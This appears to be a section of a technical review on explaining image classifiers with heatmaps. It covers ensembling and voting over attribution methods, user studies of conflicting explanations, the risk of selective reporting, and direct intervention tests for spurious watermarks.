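The benefit of combining heatmaps did not fully carry over to ROAD, the removal test with estimated fill values. On ResNet-18, with 10 per cent of the pixels removed, the ensemble tuned for infidelity scored −2.66, worse than guided backpropagation alone at −3.09 (lower is better). The ensemble tuned for stability did better than both, at −3.36. An ensemble tuned to one score reflects that score's assumptions, so these results fit the account in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026),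 which describes how such criteria differ in the alterations they compare and in how they judge the model's response.

Rewarding stability also risks favouring a method that fails other tests. Guided backpropagation was the most stable single method on three of the four convolutional networks that Decker and colleagues tested, but it fails the weight-randomisation test. They acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the methods could also spoil the combination, and recommend combining diverse ones.

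AGREE, another weighting scheme, originally gave more weight to explanations that agreed with others across similar cases (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023). Agreement is a poor measure of quality if several methods share a fault. *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025) replaced it with robustness. The new version moves the input in steps towards another example of the same class and checks whether the explanation changes to a similar degree. The weighted average and the plain mean were the most faithful combinations, and they performed similarly when the methods were equally robust.

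To extend AGREE to images, Pirie proposes comparing heatmaps by region instead of by pixel. In a study of pain in newborns, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and maps of human attention agreed more about regions such as the nose and mouth than about single pixels. The experiment did not use AGREE to combine the heatmaps, so it supports comparing larger features but does not test weighted aggregation. In *Understanding disagreement between humans and machines in XAI*, Pirie, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) also found that more faithful heatmaps could agree less at the pixel level. Choosing heatmaps for their agreement could therefore favour less faithful ones.

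### Voting on ranks

Voting avoids the scaling problem because it uses only each method's ranking of the features. In a Borda count over three pixels, each method's top pixel gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. The points are added across methods, and the pixel with the highest total ranks first overall.

| Methods that vote | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Final order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
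| Integrated Gradients, occlusion, DeepLIFT | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion, feature ablation | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1, 3, 2 |

On this image, DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients, and feature ablation is the same calculation as occlusion when each feature is a single pixel. In each row, the third method adds no new information but determines the order of pixels 2 and 3. The result of a vote can therefore depend on which family of methods has more members in the software library.

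The Kemeny-Young voting rule instead picks the order that reverses the fewest pairs in the methods' rankings. The Schulze method also starts from pairwise comparisons. Reciprocal rank fusion adds scores based on the reciprocal of each rank, so top ranks count more. None of these rules corrects for duplicate methods.

### A test of filtered votes

Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, asked when voting beats the best single method. They applied ten methods to ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121: the gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion, feature ablation, and the SHAP versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The images came from ImageNet and three medical collections of blood cells, skin lesions and breast scans. They averaged the absolute attributions within patches of 14 by 14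 pixels and kept the top 20 patches, about 8 per cent of a standard ImageNet photograph.

Voting theory often assumes that each observed ranking π is a noisy copy of a true ranking π*:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)} .$$

In this model, d is the distance between two rankings, and a larger γ means less noise. Xu and colleagues tried to keep only methods that fit the model. They combined the top n methods and measured each one's distance from the combined ranking. They then kept the smallest n whose distances fitted the model according to a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions.

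The table gives results for ResNet-18 after masking the top patches with the dataset mean. Lower values are better. Xu and colleagues define fidelity as the loss of accuracy, and consistency as the share of predictions that change. Higher values would be better under those definitions, so the numbers are presumably the accuracy that remains and the share of predictions that stay the same.

| Combination | ImageNet, fidelity | ImageNet, consistency | Skin lesions, fidelity | Skin lesions, consistency |
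|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda, unfiltered | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion, filtered | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Schulze, filtered | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Kemeny-Young, filtered | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Plain averaging did worse than the best single method on all four measures. Filtered votes did better on three, but all of them did worse on ImageNet consistency. They were not always more robust either, since their fidelity changed by 0.066 to 0.099 when salt-and-pepper noise corrupted the skin images, compared with 0.033 for the best single method. The paper reports no error bars and no results for DenseNet-121, so its claim of reliable improvement across datasets and architectures goes beyond the evidence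 it presents.

The filter can detect a method that differs from the group, but it is circular as a test of correctness because it uses the ensemble's own ranking in place of the true one. If all ten methods rank a bright edge too high, the combined ranking does too, and the distances between it and the methods' rankings stay small. Similarly, subtracting the average from each method cancels the shared error b in the error formula above.

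The test also checked for the wrong shape if it compared the distances directly with an exponential distribution. Under the noise model, the probability of a *particular* ranking falls exponentially with its distance from the true one, but some distances have more rankings than others. With three features, one ranking has no reversed pairs relative to the true ranking, two have one, two have two, and one has three. When the methods agree little, a distance of 1 is therefore more common than a distance of 0.

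Xu and colleagues measured the fidelity gains by running the classifier on masked images, so the circularity does not invalidate them. But the gains may come from dropping weak methods rather than from the noise model. Xu and colleagues do not say how they ranked the methods before taking the top n. If they ranked them by fidelity on the same test images, the filtered votes had an unfair advantage over the unfiltered ones. Comparing the filtered votes with a plain average of the same n methods would show how much the voting rule added, and choosing the methods on separate images would remove the advantage.

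Xu and colleagues also checked whether independence matters by training separate networks on separate parts of the data. They report no meaningful difference but give no numbers. Separate training makes the networks more independent, but the attribution methods would still share any tendency to highlight edges.

### Training a classifier so that its heatmaps agree

Instead of combining heatmaps after training, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the classifier. Their method, PEAR, adds a reward for agreement between two attribution methods to the usual training loss:

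$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1 - \mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big] .$$

ℓ_task penalises wrong predictions, E₁ and E₂ are the two sets of attributions, s is their Spearman correlation and p is their Pearson correlation. λ controls how much agreement matters, and μ controls which correlation counts more. The published formula has a plus sign before λ, but minimising that would reduce agreement, so the plus must be a mistake for a minus.

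One study trained small networks on three tables of bank, housing and electricity data, with six or seven features each, using a loss that rewarded agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients. On the housing data, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the loss, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

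Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data to check that the attributions had not become meaningless. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one random feature in its top five for 11.8 per cent of predictions before PEAR and 9.1 per cent after. This rules out the most basic failure but does not test whether the methods rank the useful features correctly.

PEAR also made the networks more linear, which could be a real gain because many methods agree on linear models for good reason. But weight decay, which penalises large weights, also made the networks more linear, with almost no improvement in agreement. This is unsurprising because the gradient and Integrated Gradients can differ even on a linear model. PEAR must therefore have changed something besides linearity.

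Training a classifier to make its heatmaps agree does little to show which method was right before, because the heatmaps now explain a different classifier. Their agreement is also weaker evidence about the new classifier than agreement without such training, since the training rewarded agreement whether or not the attributions were correct. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable. They did not test PEAR on images, where methods have far more features to disagree about.

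*EXAGREE* (2024) searches among almost equally accurate models for one whose explanations match the rankings that stakeholders expect. This may be a sensible way to choose a model, but the match cannot confirm that the stakeholders' expectations were correct, because the search was designed to find it.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between methods supports a claim about a classifier to the extent that they would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. Suppose two methods each highlight a watermark with probability 0.9 if the classifier uses it and 0.3 if it does not. If they err independently, both highlight it with probability 0.81 if the classifier uses it and 0.09 if it does not, so their agreement multiplies the odds that the classifier uses the watermark by 9. If the second method always gives the same result as the first, the factor is only 3. If both respond to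 bright edges and highlight the watermark with probability 0.9 whether or not the classifier uses it, the factor is 1, so their agreement provides no evidence that it does.

Agreement between two methods supports a claim only if both methods provide evidence about it. Bilodeau and colleagues showed, for example, that agreement between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values is weak evidence about the effect of small changes to a pixel. Agreement between occlusion and Integrated Gradients on a large region, with the same target score and baseline, is better evidence that the region contributed to the score, because occlusion removes the region while Integrated Gradients follows gradients. A developer can check for shared errors by repeating the comparison on a network with random weights. If the two methods agree just as well on that network, their agreement probably comes from the photograph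 and not from anything the classifier learned.

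## How do practitioners choose, and what could they do instead?

Data scientists who meet conflicting explanations mostly choose between them by habit, reputation or intuition, according to two studies by Krishna and colleagues. A more defensible approach is to decide what the heatmap should measure, pick the method that calculates it, and check important conclusions by running the classifier on altered images.

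### Interviews with data scientists

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and financial services. Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement between them. They typically looked at only the top 5 to 10 features. All but one thought attribution sizes from different methods were not directly comparable, so the measures based on these interviews use ranks and signs.

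The figures probably overstate how often developers in general encounter the problem. The researchers recruited participants through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists, and everyone they interviewed already used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work.

One interviewee had seen two explanations of a refused loan. In one, a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other it counted in favour of approval. The interviewee said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. That is a sensible way to judge the prediction, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. If the model had wrongly learned to treat bankruptcy as a good sign, the second explanation would be accurate.

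### The choice study

In the second study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 12 worked in industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews, although the paper's introduction calls the group "another set" of data scientists. These 12 were presumably the industry participants, since all the interviewees worked at companies. Because of this overlap, the two studies cover 38 people rather than 50.

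Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts. Both charts in a pair explained the same prediction, in which a neural network used seven features, such as age and number of earlier crimes, to classify a criminal defendant as at high risk of reoffending. The charts came from six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Participants who saw any disagreement between the two charts chose the one they would rely on or answered "it depends".

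Participants answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases and picked one of the two methods in the other 62 per cent, so on average they chose a method about 31 per cent of the time it was offered. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time, about twice the average, and gradient times input 7.0 per cent of the time. Each method appeared in a third of the pairs, so these percentages are based on about 40 answers per method.

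Participants' reasons for choosing a method had little to do with the particular prediction. In 33 per cent of cases, they cited the method's theory or how recent its paper was. In 32 per cent, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23 per cent they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of those who chose Integrated Gradients, 86 per cent gave its paper as the reason.

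The study contains no images, so its results are a poor guide to how people choose between heatmaps. Participants preferred KernelSHAP partly because of its reputation for working well on tables, which is no reason to prefer it on photographs. Seven bars are also much easier to compare than two heatmaps with 50,176 pixels each.

It is also unclear how severe the conflicts were. According to the main text, the researchers selected pairs with high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they chose the defendant who *maximised* the rank correlation for each pair of methods, which would select the mildest conflicts. Participants judged that the charts mostly or completely disagreed in 68 per cent of answers, but this is not an estimate of how often methods disagree, because either way the researchers selected the cases.

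Participants had no way to investigate further, and some who answered "it depends" wanted to see the feature values or ask an expert. One participant wrote that the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline or the model's immediate local behaviour. This answer fits the theory best, because Integrated Gradients measures the first and the gradient measures the second.

The researchers also asked participants about disagreements in their daily work, and 14 of the 19 who answered had encountered them. Seven of the 14 used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to resolve disagreements, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. In the paper's introduction, the first two groups are given as 86 per cent of participants, but that figure is 12 of these 14 people, not a share of all 25 participants.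 Eleven of the 19 worked with images, so these answers are more relevant to image classifiers than the choice task is.

### People looking at heatmaps

Some studies have asked people to judge heatmaps for other purposes. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision saw three heatmaps of the same image side by side and picked the most comprehensible. All three were plain gradients from networks trained in different ways, so the students were comparing networks, and the clearest heatmap might simply have come from the smoothest network.

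*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) compared two methods, Grad-CAM and an attention-based one. Three radiologists looked for a collapsed lung in 160 chest X-rays, first with only the classifier's prediction and then with a heatmap as well, and rated how useful the heatmap was. The study used 70 heatmaps from each method, 10 random ones and 10 drawn from outlines of the collapsed area. The radiologists apparently saw only one heatmap per X-ray, since there were 160 of each, so they never had to choose between conflicting heatmaps.

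Practitioners could also show users the conflict. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that places SHAP and LIME attributions next to the decision rules of the same model. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, although the one without a background in explanation methods had trouble relating the rules to the attributions. The interface handles only tabular data. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) also cites user studies in which conflicting explanations confused people and lowered their trust in the system.

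### Do heatmaps help people understand a classifier?

People may like a heatmap and still learn nothing about the classifier from it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps helped 1,150 people recruited online predict a classifier's output. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without heatmaps. Most groups also saw heatmaps for the five studied images, and each person in those groups saw only one kind.

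In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network used leaves to separate two plant families, which few non-experts can tell apart. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal tasks, half of the predictions shown to participants were wrong, so knowing the animals was not enough to predict the classifier's output.

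The table shows participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without heatmaps. A dagger marks a statistically significant improvement. The control heatmap highlighted visually striking areas without using the classifier.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
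| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps can help. In the last round of the husky task, people who trained with Grad-CAM predicted the classifier's output correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for people without heatmaps. But the best method depended on the task. The gradient was among the least useful methods in the husky task but among the most useful in the leaf task, where the differences between methods were small. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in both tasks.

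No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they highlighted in the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks, many other differences between them could produce the same correlation. One pair of fox classes also can't establish that heatmaps never help people understand errors on ImageNet.

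*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a later doctoral thesis, also concludes that heatmaps are good enough to spot biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Fel worked on the original study, so the thesis is not independent confirmation.

Deletion test results did not predict which heatmaps helped, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. The comparison used only six methods per task, so it can't rule out a moderate positive relationship, and another faithfulness score might do better. Still, this study gives developers no evidence that the heatmap with the best deletion score will help a colleague understand the classifier. Chaszczewicz argues that if people judge heatmaps by eye, even a perfect score would not be enough, because someone would still have to check that the conclusions people draw from them are useful for the task.

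People's sense of understanding is a weaker measure than their predictions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated explanation graphics with and without text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and the gains were largest among people with the least experience of such graphics. These ratings don't measure whether participants understood the models better. Fluent text could also make a misleading heatmap more convincing.

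### Picking a convenient explanation

Free choice among methods also lets people select the explanation that suits them. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes how a company could do this without changing the model or the data. The company could switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that uses random samples until it gets a convenient result, and each explanation would still be technically correct.

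Their example is a refused loan application, for which nine algorithms each looked for changes that would have led to approval. One changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, and another only the entry for other investments. By switching algorithms, the bank could include any of the 14 features in its explanation. These are counterfactual explanations of tabular data, but a developer can choose among heatmaps in the same way. For the three-pixel image, a developer could make pixel 3 look unimportant by reporting Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, or decisive by reporting the gradient.

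Rerunning a method may be the hardest form of selection to notice, because the method and its settings stay the same. Suppose LIME ranks a hospital's watermark among the top five regions in 80 per cent of runs. The chance that at least one of ten runs leaves it out is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89 .$$

Goethals and colleagues expect this kind of selection mainly where interests conflict, for example when a bank wants to hide discrimination from an applicant. Data scientists debugging their own company's model have less reason to deceive anyone, and several explanations can be useful to them. But the choice study suggests that selection could also happen without bad intent. A developer who keeps the heatmap that matches their intuition will tend to discard the one that shows an unexpected fault.

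A company can reduce the risk by committing to the method, settings and random seeds before anyone sees the heatmaps, and by reporting every method it ran. Outsiders can check whether it reported them all only if they can run the model themselves.

### Start with the question

Krishna and colleagues recommend deciding what an explanation is for before choosing a method. This avoids many conflicts, because most methods suit only some questions.

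| Question about the classifier | Calculation that answers it |
|---|---|
| Would brightening this pixel slightly raise the score? | Gradient |
| How far would the score fall if something covered this region? | Occlusion of the whole region |
| How does the change in score from a reference image divide among the regions? | Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, with that image as the baseline |
| Why did the classifier choose this class over that one? | Either of those methods, applied to the difference between the two logits |
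| Does the classifier rely on a particular mark? | Adding and removing the mark on many images |

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) emphasises the difference between explaining one class and comparing it with another class or a group of classes. For example, suppose again that the three-pixel classifier has a second class with the logit 0.8x₃. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives pixel 3 an attribution of 0.3 for the first class and 0.4 for the second. Because the method is linear, its attribution for the difference between the logits is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Pixel 3 therefore counts as evidence for the first class when that class is explained alone, but as evidence against it when it is compared with the second.

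Even after a developer states the question, more than one method may fit. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both answer the third question in the table, but they divide interactions between pixels differently. The developer can report both or ask about larger regions, where this difference may no longer matter.

### Match the settings before comparing

If two suitable methods still seem to conflict, a developer should first rule out differences in how they were set up. Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol with four steps:

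1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and the way they represent missing features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with a much larger budget, such as more samples or integration steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything matches in the first three steps.

For the first step, both methods must explain the same output, not just the same prediction. A program may explain the probability by default in one method and the logit in another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which is not about images, requires all the methods it compares on a model to explain exactly the same output, so that differences in what they explain don't distort the comparison of their quality. Herbinger and colleagues likewise don't count it as disagreement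 when one explanation covers single features and the other covers groups.

The second step makes two heatmaps comparable, but the developer still needs a baseline that suits the question. If both methods use a black baseline, they can both overlook a dark skin lesion and still agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* also warns about this bias of constant baselines.

On the three-pixel image, Integrated Gradients and occlusion pass the first three steps, so their disagreement over pixels 2 and 3 is substantive. The protocol ends without a way to decide between them.

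It also can't make every pair of methods comparable. The gradient has no baseline to match with occlusion's. The developer then has to decide whether their question is about a small change or the removal of a region.

Before relying on a method, the developer should also run a test relevant to the question and drop the method if it fails. For debugging, this rules out guided backpropagation, which fails the weight-randomisation test. For a question about two classes, the developer can test the method on a photograph that contains both. For a question about watermarks, they can do a dry run with a planted watermark. Either test is more relevant than the method's average rank in a benchmark.

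### Testing a watermark directly

A developer can answer some questions about a model without a heatmap. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear methods can be no better than guessing about a model's local behaviour. They recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs instead, and they calculated how many runs this takes in the worst case.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the score changes at all when one pixel's value varies over a range of length δ, and cares about changes of at least ε. If the score can never change faster than a rate L, a bump of height ε is at least 2ε/L wide. A randomly chosen pixel value then lands on the bump with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and the chance of finding it in n runs is

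$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n} .$$

For L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each run has a 40 per cent chance of finding the bump, so at least one of five runs finds it 92 per cent of the time. The test gives no false alarms, because a score that never changes can't trigger it.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues report that a sensitivity above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. This fits the single-pixel case, since the probability of ten successes at 40 per cent each is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. So many runs are needed because the classifier may respond only to one rare combination of the ten pixel values.

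A question about a watermark is much easier to answer, because the developer only needs to compare images with and without it. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia in chest scans, and the developer suspects that it uses a watermark from a hospital that treats many severe cases. The developer can paste the watermark into scans from other hospitals and record how the pneumonia logit changes.

Pasting in any new shape might change the score, so the test needs a control. The developer should make a second copy of each scan with a neutral mark of the same size, brightness and position, such as other letters in the same typeface. For scan i, the effect of the watermark is

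$$d_i = f(x_i \text{ with the watermark}) - f(x_i \text{ with the neutral mark}) .$$

Suppose the average of dᵢ over 200 scans is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√200 = 0.106, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.91. If the classifier gives a scan a 50 per cent probability of pneumonia, a rise of 0.7 in the logit increases that probability to 67 per cent. This result would be strong evidence that the classifier uses the watermark.

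Including the unaltered scans, the test takes 600 runs of the classifier, fewer than the mosaic study needed for a single KernelSHAP heatmap. The calculation assumes that the scans are independent, so the developer should use only one scan per patient.

The average effect alone can be misleading. If the watermark raised the score by 1 on half of the scans and lowered it by 1 on the other half, the average would be zero even though the classifier used the watermark every time. The developer should also look at the spread of the effects, compare healthy and sick patients, and count how many diagnoses change.

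Removing the watermark from the hospital's own scans is a separate test and can give a different result. Suppose these scans also have an unusual border, and the classifier adds min(1, m + b) to the score, where m is 1 if the watermark is present and b is 1 if the border is present. Removing the watermark from these scans doesn't change the score, because the border alone still adds 1. Other hospitals' scans have neither feature, so adding the watermark to them raises the score by 1. A developer who only removed watermarks would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores them.

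Removing the watermark also requires filling in the area behind it. The developer can check whether the fill itself changes the score by applying the same fill to a similar-looking area without a watermark. Adding a watermark usually isolates its effect better, because the training images included such marks but probably no patches of artificial background.

These tests show whether the watermark affects the score, but not how to divide credit between the watermark and the lungs when the two interact. They also don't show how much accuracy the classifier would lose at a new hospital, because measuring that requires labelled scans from that hospital. The biggest limitation is that the developer has to suspect the watermark before testing it. A test of the watermark wouldn't reveal that the classifier also used the border.

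The evidence is mixed on whether heatmaps can fill this gap by suggesting what to test. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on planted artefacts and found that explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also wrongly suggest that a network used an artefact. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some methods may be able to detect unknown artefacts. Practitioners therefore have reason to test suspicious highlights, and to keep looking for problems even when a heatmap looks unremarkable. Comparing accuracy across hospitals, scanners and groups of patients can reveal problems that no heatmap shows.

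### Reporting the result

Sarpong and Commey offer a checklist of ten items that a study should report about its attributions:

- the model and the exact output that the method explains
- what counts as a feature, and any rescaling, clipping or smoothing of the heatmap
- the baseline
- how the method represents missing features
- the path or sampling scheme
- which axioms the method satisfies
- the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty
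- the result of a test with random weights or shuffled labels
- at least one faithfulness score and one stability score
- known weaknesses that could affect this use

With this information, another researcher could reproduce the heatmap and see which question it answers. It would also have cleared up several ambiguities in published work, such as whether Krishna and colleagues used signed or absolute values to compute their near-zero correlation on photographs.

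The checklist does little to prevent selective reporting, however. A company could try ten methods, fill in all ten items for the most convenient one and never mention the others. Asking for one faithfulness score has a similar weakness, because different scores often favour different methods. A report should therefore also list every method and score the developer tried, and state which ones they had chosen in advance. For medical uses, Sarpong and Commey themselves favour reporting several methods in parallel and analysing where they disagree.

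A report can also specify where the methods still disagree. For the three-pixel image, it could state that Integrated Gradients and occlusion both rank pixel 1 first but order pixels 2 and 3 differently because pixels 1 and 2 are partly redundant. It could add that blacking out pixels 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 1.0. Readers can use these findings without knowing which heatmap to prefer.
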